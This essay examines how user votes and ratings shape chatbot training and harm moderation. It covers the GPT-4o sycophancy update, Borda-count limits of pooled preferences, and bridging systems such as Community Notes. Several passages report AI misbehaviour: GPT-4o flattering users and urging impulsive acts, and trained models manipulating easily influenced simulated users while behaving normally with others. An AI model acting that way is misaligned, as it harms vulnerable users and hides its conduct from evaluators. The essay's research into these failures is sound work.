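A chatbot rating comes from a single user, who has no earlier votes to follow and can't be outvoted by a larger group. But users are often rating responses about themselves, and other people whom those responses might harm have no vote.

This became a practical problem for OpenAI when an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that as well as flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

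Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later thought the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable responses. Before the release, the company's usual tests looked good, and users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

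OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so they may have been only part of the cause. They could contribute when users rate answers by whether they agree with them. For example, someone taking too much of a supplement might ask a chatbot whether to ignore their doctor. They may press thumbs-up if it praises them for trusting their own body, and thumbs-down if it tells them to stop taking it. Those ratings would reward the more dangerous answer.

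Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this risk with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Models trained to get positive feedback learned to manipulate users who were easy to influence, even when only 2% of users were. They behaved normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly reveal the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that the training method can produce this behaviour but doesn't measure how often it happens in commercial chatbots.

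*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether real users would give a response a "love" reaction. The researchers used it alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, love reactions rose by 28%. The researchers warn that models can also learn to collect these reactions without giving better answers, so developers need to balance the rewards. Keeping a separate safety reward is sensible because a loved response may still be harmful.

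### When raters want different things

Developers pool judgements from many people, whether those people are chatbot users or paid raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't in the training data, such as who the rater is or what they were asked to judge. They prove that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by their Borda count, which takes its name from a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another response:

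BC(a) = average of p(a, b) over the alternatives b.

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot how much of a supplement to take. Ninety are healthy. They like a short answer best, then the same answer with a warning about liver disease, and an off-topic answer least. The other ten have liver disease. They like the warning best, then the off-topic answer, and put the short answer last because following it could kill them. Leaving out comparisons of a response with itself, which don't affect the order, the results are:

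| Response | Preferred to short answer | Preferred to answer with warning | Preferred to off-topic answer | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | – | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Answer with warning | 10% | – | 100% | 0.55 |
| Off-topic answer | 10% | 0% | – | 0.05 |

The reward model would rank the short answer first. Suppose we could measure how much each answer matters to people. For a healthy person, the short answer is worth 2 points and the warning 1. For someone with liver disease, the short answer is worth −100 and the warning 1. The warning is therefore much better on average, at 1 point against −8.2 for the short answer. But the comparisons record only which answer people prefer, not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone.

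The researchers give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but can badly hurt the students who need the money. But the researchers also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could give control to the people with the most extreme ones.

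The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can learn any ranking, and raters who compare every pair of responses equally often. Real training only approximates these conditions. The context also isn't always hidden. A user may mention their liver disease in the prompt, and the reward model can then learn that such users need the warning.

Pairs made from forum scores can preserve even less of a minority's view. If 100 paid raters each label a pair and ten disagree with the rest, the training data contains ten labels for the minority's choice. A forum adds up all the votes before the developer makes the pair, so there is only one label, and it goes to whichever comment has the higher score. In the car forum, the 200 supporters of road charges are a fifth of the voters, but the only label for comments A and B goes against them.

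### What companies disclose, and who can still get the votes

In its account of GPT-4o, OpenAI confirms that it has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, but it doesn't say how much weight they had. Wang and colleagues added their model trained on forum votes to Qwen's internal training process and report higher scores on all eight benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, coding, writing and following instructions. The largest gain was in coding, from 56.6 to 64.5. None of the eight tested harmlessness. The final reward model was also trained on Qwen's own preference data, which the paper doesn't describe, so outsiders can't tell what the model learned about harm from that data.

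To find out whether votes make a chatbot less harmful, outsiders would need to know which votes the developer used, how it weighted them, and how the same model behaved without them. A company that says it "uses feedback to improve its models" could mean anything from fixing a broken button to training on a reward like the one that went wrong in GPT-4o.

Independent researchers will also find it harder to collect new votes. *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reddit set 31 October 2026 as the last day for new requests to use its public API, which outside programs use to read the site's data. According to Reddit's announcement, quoted in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026), the company will start cutting off unregistered apps on 12 January 2027 and end the remaining public access in March. Apps can apply to move to Reddit's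 own developer platform.

Reddit will keep its existing data agreements, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026). If those agreements include scores, some companies will be able to keep training models on new votes, while most researchers will have to study old ones. The comments in VASTU were already about ten years old when the study came out.

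## Ways to separate harm from disagreement

A hypothetical town forum has 100 raters, 80 in camp A and 20 in camp B, a religious minority. A member of B politely argues that the town should let their congregation build a larger hall. Half of camp A and nobody in camp B downvotes the comment, so it gets 40 downvotes. Another comment threatens a local councillor, and 40% of each camp downvotes it. It also gets 40 downvotes, 32 from A and 8 from B.

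The threat and the opinion received the same number of downvotes, but probably for different reasons. The forum could ask voters for their reason or add a separate button for disagreement. It could also keep the single button and consider which camp the votes came from, since both camps downvoted the threat and only one downvoted the opinion.

### Votes with reasons on Slashdot

Slashdot, a technology news site, let only some users vote and required them to give a reason. Its software chose moderators from users with good reputations and gave each of them five points to use within three days. To move a comment up or down by one point, a moderator picked a label such as "Insightful", "Funny", "Offtopic", "Troll" or "Overrated". Other users, called meta-moderators, then judged from the comment and its label whether the vote was fair. Moderators who often got "unfair" verdicts could lose the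 right to vote.

Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analysed two months of logs from 2003, with 293,608 votes and about 1.6 million verdicts on those votes by meta-moderators. The meta-moderators agreed with 94% of the positive votes they checked, but with only 77% of the negative ones. Even 77% is high enough to suggest that users broadly agreed on what deserved a downvote. But the meta-moderators were judging whether votes were fair by Slashdot's standards, so their agreement is better evidence that downvotes measure violations of community norms than that they measure harm. Of these negative labels, only "Troll" comes close to harm, and "Overrated" hardly gives a reason for the downvote.

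An "unfair" verdict counted against the moderator, but the comment kept its low score unless another moderator raised it. When at least two-thirds of meta-moderators thought a negative vote was unfair, another moderator reversed it only 40% of the time. Reversals were rarest on low-scoring comments, probably because many moderators had set their screens to hide them. Moderators reversed 57% of unfair negative votes on comments with a score of 4, but only 25% on comments with a score of −1.

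### Separate votes for quality and agreement

LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, lets readers cast two separate votes on each comment. One is for overall quality and affects the comment's position and the author's karma. The other is for agreement and affects neither. Readers can therefore upvote a good argument while marking that they disagree with it, or downvote a remark that is true but unkind.

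If the town forum copied this, the 40 people who dislike the plan for a larger hall could press "disagree" and leave the quality score alone, but they might still lower both. On the Effective Altruism Forum, which has the same two votes, comments' quality and agreement scores are strongly correlated, though no correlation coefficient appears to have been published for either site.

Quality and agreement votes may be strongly correlated because readers overrate comments they agree with, which is the problem the second button should solve. But the votes can also be correlated when the buttons work, because readers may give a true comment both kinds of vote for being true. Some of the correlation also comes from the number of readers. Suppose every comment gets a net quality vote from 30% of its readers and a net agreement vote from 20%. A comment with 1,000 readers gets +300 and +200, while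 one with 100 readers gets +30 and +20. The totals rise together even though no reader's agreement affected their view of quality. To allow for this, researchers would need to compare the share of positive votes on each button instead of the totals. They would also need to count voters instead of adding up points, because both sites give more weight to the votes of established members.

Neither button is specifically for reporting harm, so a low quality score could mean that a comment is threatening or just dull. Giving readers a separate way to express disagreement still helps. Similarly, flagging fell on Disqus once readers had a dislike button.

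### Forms that ask for a reason

In X's Community Notes, users write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. Raters can choose tags such as "insufficient sourcing". Meta has copied the system, and its raters must select a reason from a list, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content.

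X also uses these tags to look for harassment and abuse. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that SpaceXAI trained for this purpose on human-written notes and their rating tags. Before an AI program may publish notes for rating, at least 98% of its 50 latest test notes must pass the classifier. A plain count of "not helpful" ratings couldn't support this check because it would mix abusive notes with badly sourced ones.

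Voters can still give the wrong reason for a downvote. Like the partisans in Liang and Zhang's experiments, members of camp A who feel insulted by the request for a larger hall might sincerely choose "offensive" from a menu. Choosing from a menu also takes more effort than clicking an arrow, so fewer people will probably do it.

### How Community Notes discounts viewpoint

The simplest way to count the town's votes differently is to take the lower of the two camps' downvote rates. That gives 0% for the opinion and 40% for the threat, which breaks the tie. A ranking method in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) similarly treats a post as "bridging" only if it scores at least 3 with both of two groups. *Bridging Systems* (2023) calls the general idea "diverse approval", meaning approval from people who would normally disagree with the author.

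Both of these measure shared approval, but a measure of harm needs shared disapproval, because a comment that doesn't get approval from both camps may just be boring.

Community Notes has a more elaborate method, because it has over a million raters and doesn't know which camp they belong to. It codes "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, then predicts the rating that user u gives note n:

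r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is an overall mean. The rater term i_u is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. The viewpoints f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a line, which the software infers from the ratings alone. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides. The item term i_n is what remains after the model accounts for the rater's leniency and viewpoint, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

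The software picks the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that the penalty is five times as heavy on rater and item terms as on viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03), which favors explaining ratings by viewpoint where possible. X shows a note if the note's item term is at least 0.40 and it passes further checks, including one that its viewpoint is not too far from zero.

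The same model can be applied to the town's downvotes, with a downvote coded as 1 and no downvote as 0. Camp A is at +1 and camp B at −1, and the overall mean and rater terms are left out. The opinion has an item term of 0.25 and a viewpoint of 0.25, which matches its downvote rates of 50% in camp A (0.25 + 0.25) and 0% in camp B (0.25 − 0.25). The threat has an item term of 0.40 and a viewpoint of 0. The item term therefore also ranks the threat as worse, but by 0.15, compared with 0.40 when using the lower of the two camps' rates.

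This result depends on where zero is. If we move everyone 0.6 to the left, so that A is at +0.4 and B at −1.6, the average rater is at zero. The model can make the same predictions as before, but both comments now have an item term of 0.40, which is just the total divided by 100, so the correction for viewpoint has disappeared. We can't determine from the votes which zero is right. In practice the penalties determine the zero, so a technical choice partly decides how much protection a minority opinion gets.

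### How well bridging works on X

X originally showed a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful, and replaced this rule with the bridging model on 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes from before and after the change. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). Fewer notes received a verdict under the bridging model.

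The clearer finding is that raters became less divided into two camps, even though the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Bertani and colleagues suggest that users rated more notes "not helpful" because this was an easy way to earn the reputation they needed to write notes. This can't explain much of the increase, because X introduced that reputation score in September 2022, the last month of their data.

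*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of a score that rises when a user's rating matches the final verdict on a note and falls when it doesn't. After the score was introduced, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 users who were active before and after, the correlation between ratings and shared viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

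Bertani and colleagues saw declining division as a benefit of bridging, while Alimohammadi and colleagues saw it as a sign that minority raters were hiding their opinions to keep their influence. Both may be partly right. The division began to weaken in March 2022, months before X rewarded conformity, but long-standing users shifted more than new ones after the reward began. If raters do hide their disagreement, bridging becomes less useful, because apparent agreement between the camps may come from people guessing the verdict.

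In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) examined 1.9 million notes. Of those that marked a post as misleading, X showed about 12%, rejected about 3% and left 85% undecided. Around the 2024 US presidential election, X showed 6.9% of notes about the election, compared with 14.7% of all notes and 39% of notes about scams and impersonation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti think this gap follows from the design, since people of all political views dislike scams but disagree about candidates. The study can't rule out that some election notes were also worse. A comment that only one camp downvotes may still be harmful, just as a post without a note may still be inaccurate.

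Notes also fail because they get too few ratings. The penalty pulls the item term towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome it. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) found that about a third of the 529,847 unpublished notes that met X's other main conditions had enough support but not enough ratings. In simulations for *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the model wrongly held back 1.3% of helpful notes when every rater rated every note, and over 40% with incomplete ratings and more realistic conditions. A small subreddit where most comments get a handful of votes would have the same problem.

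Even with plenty of ratings, one line may not be enough to describe how people disagree. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings with two lines. The main line ran from left to right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most.

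That doesn't prove X should have published the other notes, which may also have been less helpful. Both versions of the model gave them low item terms. But in the one-line version, such a note looks mildly unpopular with everyone, while the two-line version shows that people at one end of the second line found it helpful. In a measure of harm, the same difference would separate a comment that mildly annoys everyone from one that frightens a particular group.

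Bridging doesn't end herding either. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that after X displays a note, raters with a similar viewpoint become more favourable to it and raters with the opposite viewpoint become less so. The split was greatest for notes that later disappeared. Bridging also doesn't give everyone an equal say. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings.

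### Bridged ratings and language models

A 2025 research proposal, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, suggested training language models on these ratings, a method it called "reinforcement learning from community feedback". SpaceXAI has since done something similar. Miller and colleagues describe CN Grok, a version of the company's Grok model with extra training on what raters had found helpful. Another customised Grok model predicts whether X would show a draft note and filters out drafts that would probably fail. Because the bridging model decides which notes X shows, both Grok models are learning partly from agreement between camps.

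The program that uses these models wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that X showed. It is good at writing notes that pass. But Miller and colleagues didn't compare it with the same model trained on simple vote totals, so we don't know how much the bridging contributed.

Researchers have also used bridging to evaluate models. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) uses the item term as a score to compare notes by humans, by AI, and by both together. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) had a language model write 1,614 notes and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using ratings from 42,521 people. They conclude that the AI notes did better among raters across the political spectrum.

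However, the advantage varied a lot by viewpoint. In one of their models, it was about 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. A single average would have hidden this difference, which is a good reason to report results by viewpoint even if a developer doesn't use bridging for anything else.

All of this concerns whether fact-checking notes are helpful, not whether a chatbot becomes less harmful. A developer could still use the same idea to make preference pairs from forum votes. In the town example, the opinion and the threat have the same total downvotes, so comparing totals gives no label. If each is scored by the lower of the two camps' downvote rates instead, the opinion becomes the preferred response. This would correct some of the bias towards majorities described by the Borda result, which comes from ranking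 responses by their average support. Its effect on harmlessness would depend on whether both camps notice the harm.

### A slur that only its targets recognise

Now suppose someone on the town forum refers to camp B by a nickname. It sounds like a local joke, but members of B know it from websites that call for attacks on them. In camp B, 90% of raters downvote the comment, compared with 5% in camp A.

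| Comment | Downvoted by A | Downvoted by B | Total downvotes | Lower of the two rates | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil minority opinion | 50% | 0% | 40 | 0% | 25% |
| Threat | 40% | 40% | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| Coded slur against B | 5% | 90% | 22 | 5% | 47.5% |

The total already understates the problem because B is small, and taking the lower rate understates it further. The slur looks about half as bad as the threat by total downvotes, but only an eighth as bad by the lower rate, which makes it hardly different from the civil opinion. The rule ignores disapproval from only one camp, so it protects the opinion but also ignores the slur.

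The item term in the Community Notes model could catch the slur, depending on where the viewpoint scale has its zero. If camp A is at +1 and camp B at −1, the slur's term is the average of the two camps' rates, 47.5%, the highest of the three comments. If zero is at the average rater instead, the term drops to 22%, the lowest. A site that also ignores comments with extreme viewpoints, as X does with notes, may well discard the slur anyway, because it divides the camps more than the other two comments do.

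Systems that check the raters could also go wrong. Suppose the town forum used Slashdot's meta-moderation, and people called a downvote fair only if they would have cast it themselves. Then 78 of the 100 raters would call it unfair to label the slur "Troll", and the members of B who recognised it could lose their right to vote. X's reputation score creates a similar risk for anyone who often sees a problem that others miss. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable once the model accounts for their viewpoint, even if they disagree with the majority. That would stop the forum punishing B's members for disagreeing, but the model could still attribute their shared reaction to the slur to their viewpoint.

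The Oversight Board has a related worry about Meta's plans. A model that measures disagreement along one axis can miss divisions of religion, language or caste, so that a harmful note appears because the majority groups agree on it. In the town, camp A might consist of 40 left-wing and 40 right-wing residents who disagree about everything else. If 5% of each group downvotes the slur, a model that bridges only left and right will count the slur as acceptable to both sides. Participants in the Board's discussions with outside experts also warned that consensus systems may favour majority power over accuracy.

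It is unclear how often real groups differ this much. Black and white raters in Sap and colleagues' study differed only slightly on anti-Black posts, and outsiders in Suvarna and colleagues' study were, if anything, more likely to call posts toxic than the groups concerned. So openly hostile posts will probably draw some disapproval from everyone. Coded language is harder to handle, because people use it so that outsiders won't understand.

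### Giving targeted groups more weight

The forum could make B's votes count for more. If B's downvote rate has a weight of w and A's has a weight of 1 − w, the slur's score is 0.05 + 0.85w, which exceeds the threat's 0.40 when w is above about 0.41. Since B has a fifth of the raters, each of its members would need nearly three times as much influence as a member of A.

A member of A might also write a polite comment arguing that the larger hall would bring too much traffic, and 90% of B and 5% of A might downvote it too. This comment would get the same score as the slur no matter how much weight B's votes have, because the votes on both are identical. Giving B's votes more weight would catch more attacks on its members, but it would also let them push down criticism of their plans.

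The forum could reduce this problem by asking B a clearer question, such as whether the comment attacks them. In experiments by Enock and colleagues, people flagged abuse of their own side far more often than criticism of it. Giving extra weight to the targeted group's flags therefore seems much safer than giving extra weight to its downvotes. It would work less well if members knew their flags counted more and began using them to win arguments.

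The forum would also have to decide who counts as a targeted group. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) describes an argument that hate against marginalised groups is more serious because it recalls a history of violence and oppression that hate against powerful groups does not. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) gives three options for dominant groups: never count attacks on them as hate speech, always count them on the same terms, or count only the worst, such as calls for violence. All three are defensible, and voting data can't show which one the forum should use. Groups can also be powerful in one place and vulnerable in another; for example, Camp B might be the majority in the next town.

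The forum would also need to know who belongs to B. Most forums don't ask about religion, many members wouldn't want to answer, and anyone could lie to give their votes extra weight. Guessing membership from votes would avoid asking but would misclassify people, and a list of probable members of a threatened minority is itself dangerous.

Some of these difficulties go away if a model predicts how different people would rate a comment, because the forum then needs personal details only from the raters who supply training data. Stanford researchers introduced an influential version of this, called jury learning, in 2022. The model learns to predict individual raters' labels instead of one majority label. The developer chooses the make-up of a jury, and the software combines the jurors' predicted labels into a verdict. If the predictions are accurate, a ten-person jury that matched the town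 (eight from A and two from B) would cast about two downvotes against the slur. A jury with five from each camp would cast about five, and one drawn entirely from B would cast nine.

The developer still has to choose the jury. A jury from group B makes sense for an insult aimed at group B but not for a dispute about traffic, so somebody has to decide which kind of comment it is. The predictions may also be poor for small groups with few raters in the training data and for code words that appeared after training.

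Elle (2025) reports in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models still match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting a model to take a particular group's perspective was not enough to fix this. *RMGAP* (2026) provides 1,097 test cases, including some on safety, for checking whether reward models adapt to different preferences. Adapting to users' preferences for short or long answers is desirable, but adapting to a user who enjoys slurs makes a model worse.

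Siththaranjan and colleagues' method needs no groups. It predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, so a developer can avoid responses that some people would rate very badly. On the town forum, it would flag the slur, since a fifth of raters strongly object to it. It would also flag the argument for a larger hall if some of A's members hate it enough.

### Written rules for severe harm

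Another approach is to take the worst cases out of voting. A rule against threats lets a moderator remove the threat against the councillor whether 40 people downvote it or none do, and the rule doesn't apply to the request for a larger hall. Meta does this alongside its notes. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, the company still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, and uses trusted outside partners to help find it.

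Rules also work faster than bridging when someone enforces them promptly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in early 2025, half of the notes X eventually showed appeared more than 15 hours after the original post. That is far too slow for a comment giving out somebody's address. Rules can also cover harm that neither camp notices. If both camps on a home-remedies forum like a supplement, bridging won't flag a post that recommends a dangerous dose, but a moderator with a list of safe doses can remove it.

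The main objection is that whoever writes and applies the rules may share the majority's blind spots. A moderator from camp A who is applying a rule against slurs may see the coded nickname as a harmless joke. Adding the nickname to a list of banned words would help until people invented another, but it would also remove comments by members of B who quote the word to complain about it. With broad rules, moderators could again treat disagreement as harm, for example by using a ban on "divisive" content to remove the argument for a larger hall.

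For the slur, rules work best together with reports from the people it targets. The forum could send a comment to a moderator once a few people report it as an attack on a group, without waiting for the other camp to agree. The reporters could explain what the nickname means. The moderator would then decide by the written rule, not by the number of reports, so an organised group couldn't remove a comment just by reporting it. But the group could still waste the moderator's time, for example if the 40 people who downvoted the request for a larger hall all reported it as an attack on the town.
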